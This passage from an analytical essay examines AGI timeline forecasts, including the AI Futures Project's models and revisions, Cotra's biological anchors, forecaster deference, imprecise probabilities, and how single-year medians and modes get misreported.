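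The third anchor is revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The forecasters extended this relationship to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and they also had to guess how fast revenue would grow. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth. If full automation required 100 times the present revenue, reaching that level would take two years at tenfold growth and almost three at fivefold.

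All three anchors gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and it made him somewhat more confident. His reasoning has some force, because staff surveys, task lengths and sales figures go wrong for different reasons. If one anchor had given 2028 and another 2045, at least one would have been badly off.

The agreement deserves little weight, partly because the same people chose the inputs for every anchor, including three end points that nobody has observed. They admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased" to confirm their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his own speed-up inputs.

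Some agreement among the three dates was also likely from the start, because when a quantity doubles every few months, even a fourfold error in the end point moves the date by less than a year. The anchors also share the rest of the model, including its forecast of computing power, so a mistake there would shift all three dates together. A better test would be to give each anchor to a different person who hadn't seen the other results.

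The authors also disagreed with one another, even though they shared a model. After each chose inputs and adjusted the output by judgment, their medians were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Their 90% quantiles were 2030, 2050 and 2070, respectively. All of these dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown.

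In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The model was wrong about how quickly AI would speed up AI research, even though its anchors agreed.

The November post forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI for which a company would give up all its human researchers. It applies several methods to much the same evidence. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. Another method runs the full model many times with different inputs and keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up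 of only 1.2x in May 2026 makes the forecast later.

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The blogger thezvi, discussing the same report in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat under 50%. He notes that when growth is exponential, small changes in acceleration can move a date a long way.

### A curve that reaches infinity

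The shape of a trend can matter as much as its speed. The AI Futures Project has argued that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. If an AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, but an exponential curve stays finite at every date.

A physicist argued in the AI Futures Project's comments that no finite system has an infinite time horizon, and that an AI doesn't need one to surpass people. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering does only ten years of engineering, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo defended the faster curve but agreed that an exponential curve with a lower required horizon was a reasonable alternative, and users can choose it in the model.

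titotal, the blogger who later worked through LEAP's arithmetic, had made this curve a main target in a June 2025 critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the whole infinite series takes

$$5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = 50 \text{ months.}$$

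On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. If full automation requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, an AI that starts at one hour reaches that horizon in 34 months, and one that starts at one minute reaches it in 42. On an ordinary exponential curve with 5-month doublings, they would take 55 and 84 months. Starting with a horizon 60 times shorter therefore adds about 7 months on the accelerating curve, compared with about 29 on the exponential one.

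titotal's complaint was that a model so insensitive to what AI can do today takes its date mainly from the assumed curve, which past data did little to support. Lifland accepted some of the errors that titotal had found and corrected them, but he kept the accelerating curve as a serious possibility for the reason about tasks of every length. The project has since moved in titotal's direction. Its August post lists disagreement about this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method, and gives more weight to the coding speed-up partly because its growth looks closer to exponential.

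### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and when a developer could afford it. She based her estimates of the computation on "biological anchors", such as the processing done by a human brain and all the computation performed by animal brains over the course of evolution.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's brain estimate started with the brain's processing speed. She used that to estimate a model size of about 10<sup>15</sup> adjustable parameters, and used the model size to estimate about 10<sup>30</sup> operations of training. She then multiplied the training figure by a number that depends on how long the AI must wait to find out whether an action worked. Her median fell in the 2050s.

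In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander finds that the strange-looking anchors held up fairly well and that the main mistake was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the later figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030.

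Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input, which she took mainly from one study of image recognition. She let readers change her assumptions, but her own distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in Alexander's 2026 discussion. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out one reason: the model used single values for important inputs that should have been distributions. Uncertainty about those inputs therefore couldn't widen the final curve.

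A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have led Cotra to choose the 2050s in advance, in which case a better estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led her to change another input. Alexander doubted this because she had used the only suitable study at the time. The commenter replied that Cotra's later revision made about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so she could have adjusted other inputs. Nobody can tell from the published model who is right, because Cotra could have reached the same inputs by estimating each on its merits or by choosing them to fit a date.

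### What a date requires

Models are more informative when someone starts from a date and works backwards. Suppose a forecaster in August 2026 thought that full coding automation would arrive at the end of 2035. With the same assumed speed-ups of 2x now and 20x at automation, the excess over 1x would have to double only about every 26 months. At that rate it would grow by about 20% in seven months, whereas in Anthropic's surveys it grew twelvefold in that time.

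The forecaster could instead accept the 5-month doubling and argue that full automation needs a much larger speed-up, but this can't justify such a late date. Nine years of such doublings would bring the speed-up to about 6 million, which is beyond any plausible end point. To defend the date, the forecaster has to believe that the surveys are badly wrong, that growth will slow sharply because money, chips or political permission run out, or that a few tasks will remain hard to automate for years. Any of these could be true, and other people can look for evidence about each.

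For automation to arrive as early as January 2027, if the speed-up was 2x in August, its excess over 1x would have had to double about every five weeks, faster than even the uncorrected surveys suggested. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months instead, the speed-up would already have had to be about 8x in August, twice what staff had reported in April.

Ruth's median of 2035 could still be right, because she is forecasting AGI. She could accept that AI will automate coding in 2028 and still expect it to take another seven years to match people at everything else. But she would need a reason for the seven years, since automated programmers would presumably speed up the rest of the work. Lifland and his colleagues expect a much shorter gap and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

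A median of 2383 is much harder to defend. It follows from Davidson's formula with f = 1/300, but only for someone who knows nothing about AI since 1956 except that AGI hasn't arrived.

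## What does intuition add, and should it be put into numbers?

When asked for a date, modellers usually adjust their model's output for whatever they think the model leaves out. The result is an all-things-considered forecast. The AI Futures Project uses this term in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* for its forecasts of what will happen in the world.

The adjustments can be large. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for the *AI 2027* scenario, used two models to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any of its best engineer's coding tasks much faster and more cheaply. One model extrapolated time horizons. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. Three professional forecasters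 from the company FutureSearch also took part.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmark-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | (not used) | 2032 | 2033 |

Every adjustment moved the median later. In December 2025, eight months after publication, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They consider that reliance unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

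Intuition had also shaped the models' inputs. One input was the time needed to close the gap between coding tasks with automatic checks and tasks with only a vague description. Lifland wrote that this intuitively didn't seem hard and allowed six months for it, with an 80% interval from less than one month to 45 months. The FutureSearch forecasters allowed 18 months. Lifland added another 5.5 months for gaps that nobody had thought of, so when he later pushed the final date back to allow for unknown problems, he counted them twice.

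### Correcting a model by feel

Lifland's own estimate of 2030 looked better or worse as the benchmark-and-gaps model changed and its errors were found. The model's median was originally December 2028. In May 2025, he improved the model after suggestions from a reader, and the median moved to March 2030, close to his own estimate. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the median by eight months. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed that a bug in the original code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development, which affected the median by about nine months.

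By the end of 2025, Lifland's adjustment looked too small. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the replacement model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had adjusted and that 2030 looked more accurate than December 2028. But by November, he and his co-authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development, and such an AI could presumably replace programmers too. The definitions differ, but the unadjusted date of December 2028 may turn out to be closer.

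All of these comparisons are with later forecasts, because the event hasn't happened. A company that forecasts its monthly sales can check whether its managers' corrections reduce the error. Lifland has only one correction to judge, so his experience is weak evidence that such corrections help. The bug is a better reason to distrust a model's raw output, because new models often contain errors that their builders haven't found.

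In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland again moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors, but by less than before, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than it did in the model. Brendan Halstead felt the model was too confident, so he cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Both cuts are about 10 percentage points, but the second almost doubles the chance that an Automated Coder comes after January 2035.

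Daniel Kokotajlo mostly kept the model's output. He judged that events were unfolding at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast one month earlier.

Doubt about a model doesn't obviously justify making its dates later. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky debates an invented character, Humbali, who says that anyone who might be wrong should spread their probability more widely, which makes the median later. Yudkowsky replies with an extremely widely spread forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. That forecast also implies about a 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

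A forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect errors in one direction. Yudkowsky moves his own forecasts somewhat later because events have tended to take longer than he expected. Halstead had reasons for both an earlier and a later date. New evidence that AI was good at choosing research directions suggested an earlier date, as did data-centre spending above the level assumed in the model. But he thought that AI's reasoning or alignment might become a bottleneck, and that unknown factors should make the median later.

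### Borrowing other people's dates

Forecasters also adjust their estimates towards other people's views, a practice they call deference. Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time, for example, partly reflected the views of Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Deference makes sense because other people may know things the forecaster doesn't, and few people know a lot about all of chips, algorithms and politics.

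However, deference makes published forecasts less independent. Suppose three forecasters, Edith, Mia and Leo, have medians of 2031, 2040 and 2055, which average 2042. Edith publishes hers first. Mia then publishes the midpoint between her date and Edith's, in 2035. Leo publishes the midpoint between his date and the average of the two he has seen, in 2044. The three published dates average about 2037, five years earlier than the average of their own views. Edith's opinion accounts for 62.5% of that average and Leo's for 17%, only because of the order in which they published. The published dates also span 13 years instead of 24, so the three seem to agree more than they do.

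Some forecasters try to prevent such cascades by publishing roughly what they would believe if they didn't defer to others. One gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. This forecaster said deferring would widen the distribution a little, making the median later but also raising the probability of very early dates.

Anyone who defers has to choose whom to defer to. Deferring to the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey would move a forecaster's median towards 2042, while deferring to the junior AI professionals in Epoch AI's account would move it towards 2030. Humbali wants Yudkowsky to move towards the views of Humbali's own friends, and Yudkowsky asks why he shouldn't poll everybody on Earth instead. Yudkowsky says he will respond to arguments, but not to disagreement alone. That goes too far, because disagreement from a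 well-informed colleague suggests that one may have missed something, even before the colleague explains why they disagree.

People may also struggle to say what their own view is. In 2026, Greenblatt gave a median of early 2031 for fully automated AI research and placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After examining his numbers more closely, he said he was nearer to Lifland and that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Some disagreement between forecasters may therefore come from when each happened to write down a date.

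### What a decision implies

A common argument for stating probabilities anyway is that decisions depend on them. Suppose Ruth is considering a five-year degree that will be useless if AGI arrives before she finishes. On her own scale, the finished degree is worth 10 and the job she could take instead is worth 4. If p is the probability that AGI arrives within five years, she should enrol when

$$10(1-p) > 4,$$

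which means when p is below 60%.

If Ruth enrols, an observer can infer only that she is acting as if p is below 60%, because she would make the same choice at 5% or 55%. Narrowing her probability to a single number would take many decisions with different stakes. Her decisions may also conflict. She might enrol and, on the same day, refuse to lend a friend money for five years because she is almost certain that AGI will arrive first.

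Writing down a probability makes such conflicts easier to notice, as with Paul's two prices. Stated numbers also help other people find and correct mistakes, as they did with Cotra's model.

### Yudkowsky's refusal to name years

Yudkowsky considers naming particular years "cognitively harmful". He fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them, and that he would then give those probabilities too much weight. This is plausible, since people can often recognise a face they couldn't describe well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Similarly, any of Smallcastle's three conflicting answers about THETA sales might have been a poor guide to what he knew. Yudkowsky also worries that thinking about timelines is bad for people's mental health.

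But Yudkowsky says that he must have an implicit probability distribution or else be acting incoherently, and that his behaviour seems to reveal a median well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten notes that he also gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Because he refuses to name a year, his implicit median is harder for anyone, including him, to examine.

He advises choosing plans that would work with two years' warning or less. Someone can follow this advice without a median if the plans require little commitment. Ruth can't use it to decide whether to start the degree, because a five-year commitment may be worth making even if AGI could arrive with little warning.

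Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late, and he was probably right. According to Astral Codex Ten, a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current views range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But his "well before 2050" could mean 2028 or 2040, so it is hard to tell how good his intuition was.

### Bouchard's random number

Yarrow Bouchard, the critic of the LEAP survey, declines to give a median because nobody has shown how to find one. When a poll question called for a median year within roughly the next 275 years, Bouchard used a random number generator, got 133 years, and asked why anyone should expect to do better. On this view, predicting when scientists will discover how intelligence works might require knowing what they will discover. Four prominent AI researchers also each favour a different route to AGI. The models don't fully resolve this objection,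 because their end points are guesses about AI systems that don't exist yet.

However, Bouchard also put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Spreading the probability evenly over 275 years would give the first ten about 3.6%, more than 300 times as much. Bouchard therefore doesn't think every year is equally likely. Bouchard's reason is that today's neural networks won't become AGI just by getting bigger. If that reason justifies a firm probability for 2035, it should justify at least a rough one for 2045.

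Bouchard's numbers also support Yudkowsky's worry about putting intuitions into words. Bouchard had put the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, by comparing it with a third-party candidate's chance of winning a US presidential election. Bouchard then learned that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given an independent candidate a 1 in 5,000 chance in 2016, and lowered the limit for AGI to 1 in 5,000. Nothing about AI had changed, and Bouchard said the underlying feeling hadn't either. The two limits are roughly the chances of tossing ten and twelve heads in a row, and few people could feel the difference.

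### A committee of probabilities

Someone who has no reason to prefer 50% to 40% could instead report a range. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that nobody could give every probability a number, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Philosophers now usually represent such a view with a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a complete and coherent set of probabilities. If P is the committee and X is an event, the lowest and highest probabilities its members give are

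$$\underline{P}(X)=\inf_{p\in P}p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X)=\sup_{p\in P}p(X).$$

Suppose Ruth's committee gives between 40% and 60% for AGI by the end of 2035. That range reflects doubt about which of the committee's many curves to use, whereas her interval of dates, 2030 to 2050, comes from a single curve and reflects doubt about when AGI will arrive.

The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that a precise probability can misrepresent the evidence. If nothing Ruth knows favours 50% over 45%, choosing 50% implies information she doesn't have, and even a perfect reasoner with her evidence shouldn't settle on either number. Defenders of precise probabilities reply that only her limited ability to calculate and introspect stops her from finding the right number. Greenblatt's changing answers are consistent with both views.

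Raising one prize slightly can test whether Ruth is indifferent or undecided. Suppose she can't choose between $1,000 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and $1,000 if a half-orange wheel stops on orange. If she considers the bets equally good, raising the AGI prize to $1,010 should make her prefer that bet. If she is undecided, she may still be unable to choose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this answers the objection that indecision and indifference never lead to different behaviour.

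Another test is Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a dislike of unknown odds would explain them. Or people may suspect that the person offering the bet has rigged the urn.

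An interviewer could look for the same pattern in Ruth's beliefs about AGI by using the wheel twice, once for a bet that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035 and once for a bet that it won't. If she has a single probability, the two orange shares should add up to 100%. If she settles at 40% both times, the missing 20 points might reflect an imprecise belief.

Reporting only a range for each date loses information. Suppose Ruth reports 20% to 30% for AGI by the end of 2030 and 40% to 60% by the end of 2035. 2030 then passes without AGI, and each committee member updates separately. If one member had given 20% and 40%, and another 30% and 60%, their new probabilities for 2035 would be 25% and 43%. If one had instead given 30% and 40%, and the other 20% and 60%, they would be 14% and 50%. Readers need each member's whole curve to tell these cases apart.

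### Choosing with a range

A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If Ruth's committee gives 20% to 40% for AGI within five years, every member is below the 60% limit and she should take the degree. If the job were worth 7 instead of 4, the limit would be 30% and the committee would disagree about whether she should take the degree.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. Suppose Ruth must choose one of three options, and her committee puts the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 at 40% to 60%.

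| Option | Average value at 40% | At 50% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 | $40 | $50 | $60 |
| $100 if it does not | $60 | $50 | $40 |
| $45 for certain | $45 | $45 | $45 |

Isaac Levi's rule allows any option that at least one committee member ranks best, so Ruth may take either ticket but not the $45. Peter Walley's more permissive rule excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. It allows all three, because each ticket is worth less than $45 to someone on the committee. A cautious rule that compares worst cases selects the $45.

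But Ruth can do better than $45 by tossing a fair coin to choose a ticket. She then has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the probability of AGI, so every member values the toss at $50. The cautious rule therefore leads to a poor choice if it ignores this option. Seamus Bradley, who discusses Levi's and Walley's rules in his thesis on scientific uncertainty, concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

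The philosopher Adam Elga argues that imprecise probabilities also cause trouble when choices come one after another. Suppose someone offers Ruth a bet that loses $50 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and wins $60 if it doesn't. Once she has decided, she gets a second offer with the payoffs reversed. Taking both bets would earn her $10 for certain. But members of her committee put the average gain from each bet anywhere from −$6 to $16, so both Levi's rule and Walley's allow her to refuse each one. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because at any probability at least one of the bets has a positive average gain.

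If Ruth could decide on both bets at once, every member would prefer taking both to taking neither. She could also plan to accept at least one. But if she then refused the first, she would have to accept the second, even though its payoffs would be the same if nobody had ever offered her the first. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't made his case. The example still shows that Ruth needs more than a range to choose sensibly, because she must also keep track of her earlier decisions.

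Another drawback of a very wide range is that evidence may barely narrow it, a problem called belief inertia that Vallinder examines in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Suppose a committee includes every possible opinion about a coin, however stubborn. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, some members are still almost certain that the next toss will be tails, and the committee's range still runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. If each member instead treats their starting opinion as worth no more than ten earlier tosses, the range for heads narrows to between 82% and 91%. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Someone still has to decide how stubborn the members may be, which for AGI is another matter of judgment.

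### What readers make of the number

A precise probability can mislead readers about how much evidence there is. If Ruth gives 50%, readers can't tell whether she would resist changing it to 40%. Caveats may not help much. Yudkowsky argues that long reports with many alternative calculations often give their conclusions more authority, even when the authors list all the ways they could be wrong.

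Ranges can mislead too. A reader may think the true probability must lie between 40% and 60%, or quote only the end that suits an argument. Ruth would also find it hard to explain why her range starts at 40% rather than 37%.

She could avoid some of these problems by saying that she would use 50% for decisions but has little reason to prefer it to 40% or 60%, and by saying how much she has deferred to other people. The August update does something similar by showing the model's output beside each author's adjusted forecast. A reader who thinks Halstead had no good reason to lower the model's 70% to 60% can use 70% instead.

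## What does a forecaster mean by naming one year?

Most people who hear an AI forecast hear only one year, without the model, the adjustments or the probability curve behind it. That year is usually a median, but it can also be a mode, a median that holds only under some condition, or the date of an event in a story. A forecaster can honestly give all of these on the same day, and the answers can differ by several years.

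### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. At publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's later history of their views. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that he gave only about a 20% chance to events moving as fast as in the story.

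Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024 and moved to 2028 shortly before publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives two reasons for keeping the original year: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, and changing it would have been annoying. A story also needs a definite date for each event. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had seen no good scenarios that tried to depict the future from start to finish.

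The authors wrote the story one period at a time, which also made an early date likely. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by the researcher Max Harms, describes the method as imagining the most plausible next step each time. Harms compares the result to the planning fallacy, the habit of estimating how long a project will take by assuming nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking 4 months and a 40% chance of taking 10. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will have every stage take 4 months and the project finish in 20. This is the most likely single story, but its probability is only 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 8%. There are ten ways for exactly two stages to run late, and together they have a probability of 35%. The most likely total is therefore 32 months, which is also the median and is a year longer than the writer's estimate.

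Harms thought real events would be lopsided in the same way, because a war or a strict law could slow AI down by more than any breakthrough could speed it up. He put the median version of the story around 2030 or 2031. He also predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

### A delay of seven years, or of two and a half

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that his timelines had been longer than 2027 when the AI 2027 scenario was published and were now a bit longer still, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the scenario, responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, which concludes that AGI is not coming in 2027. A median of 2030 doesn't imply that. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 had its median in 2030 and still gave a 27% chance by 2028.

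After the AI Futures Project released a new model that winter, the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, in a story that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the same story, contrasts 2027 with new dates in the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It does mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other team members had later dates in mind. TechCentral.ie reported the same change.

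The AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had compared the mode of an older forecast with a different kind of number. The new model's website displayed the date produced by setting every input to its median. The default inputs were Lifland's, although several articles attributed the result to Kokotajlo. That date can differ from the median of the model's forecast. In the five-stage project, each stage has a median length of 4 months, so setting every input to its median gives 20 months, but the true median is 32 months.

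Comparing each person's median for AGI with the same person's earlier median shows a smaller delay.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years later |

For the last two changes, a bare year counts as the middle of that year, as it does when the project plots old forecasts. The newspapers were right that the forecasters had moved their dates later, and the project concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied any error.

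In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again after having pushed them later. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

A mode can also jump when a forecast has barely changed. In 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked Kokotajlo why his modal year had moved from 2027 to 2028. By the reader's account, Kokotajlo's probability of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%. When two neighbouring years are almost equally likely, a shift of one or two percentage points can change which one is the mode.

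### Alexander's 2031

In June 2026, Alexander published a forecast for AGI, which he defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. For readers who found this too probabilistic, he added that AGI arrives in 2031 in his "modal scenario".

If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his numbers imply these densities.

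| Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to the end of 2027 | 25% | about 17 points |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 3.6 points |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 2.3 points |
| After 2045, or never | 25% | |

On these numbers, AGI is more than four times as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2031. If "by 2027" means "before 2027 begins", the difference is even larger, because the first 25% of the probability would then fall within about six months.

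Alexander's quantiles don't strictly rule out a mode in 2031, because they don't specify how he spreads probability within each period. But either 2027 or the rest of 2026 must have at least 12.5%. To exceed that, 2031 would need more than half of the 25 points for 2028–2034, leaving about 2 points for each of the other six years. Alexander gives no reason for such a spike.

He probably meant something else by "modal". He attributes his probability for dates after 2045 mainly to a residual worry that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and a storyteller would naturally leave that possibility out. Among the 75% of cases in which AGI arrives by 2045, the median date is when his curve reaches 37.5%, which is mid-2031 if the probability is spread evenly within each period. He may not have calculated this, but 2031 is a reasonable date for a story in which his general picture of AI is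 correct.

The rest of his scenario is also faster than his medians. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year) arrives in the late 2030s, about seven years after AGI. His median for that gap is ten years.

So Alexander's quantiles are coherent, and the only problem is the word "modal", which can still mislead someone who plans around it. By Alexander's numbers, a reader who planned to be ready by 2031 would have a 25% chance of being at least three years late.

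### Conditions in the footnotes

In a footnote, Alexander also makes his dates conditional on there being no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause in AI research. Elsewhere in the post, he gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI reaches the point where people could no longer stop it. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years.

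His probability of AGI by 2034 with no conditions attached could therefore be much lower than 50%. If every such pause began before AGI and delayed it past 2034, only the other 60% of cases would count, and the probability would be

$$0.60 \times 0.50 = 30\%.$$

The true figure is probably higher, since some pauses would come after AGI or end early. Nobody can calculate it from the post, because Alexander doesn't say when he expects a pause to start.

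The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, but the authors settled on this condition only in August 2026. The project admits that, until then, its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. In practice, the authors hadn't thought much about the matter, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Two authors' earlier medians may therefore differ partly because they made different assumptions about governments.

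The authors want companies to pause, so it suits their purpose to describe what they expect if nobody does. But someone deciding whether to start a five-year degree needs a forecast that includes the chance of a pause.

### The experts' 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) makes the condition easier to remove. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave it an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

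The Institute's heading for this result gives the 2050 median without the condition, so a reader could easily conclude that experts think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives lower figures.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

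The unconditional median is the date when the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The figure of 62.5% is halfway between those for 2050 and 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those years, the median falls in 2057, seven years after the year in the heading.

Strictly, though, the Institute's medians can't be multiplied in this way, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

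| Expert | AGI by 2100 | By 2050, if by 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own probabilities for 2050 is 30%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the experts who were surest of AGI also expected it soonest. Real experts probably tend to follow that pattern, so 40% and 2057 may be close. The Institute could check by multiplying each panelist's two answers and then taking the median of the results.

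The date also depends on what the panelists will accept as AGI. The question describes a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Even after a system meets the definition, half the panel must agree that it has, which could take years, since people have already argued for years about whether AGI exists.

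### More than one number

Single years can make two people seem further apart than they are. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (November 2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a forecaster known for later dates. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Some of that 13-year gap exists because the dates refer to different events. Asked about the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but both said that the difference wasn't huge and that either probability called for a serious plan.

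Giving two points on the curve at least shows that the forecast covers a range of years. For the survey of AI researchers, Adamczewski recommends describing the feasibility of full automation as "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and "probably" (80%) by 2103. If that is too long, he would say that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. The shorter version is riskier because a reader may take 2048 as the earliest possible date, although the median expert gives a 20% chance that it comes sooner.

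Alexander gave three quantiles, which are enough to calculate density roughly. If he had given only his median, nobody could have noticed that 2031 was an unlikely choice for his mode. Adding the 5% and 95% quantiles would show the extremes, which matter most to people preparing for very early dates.

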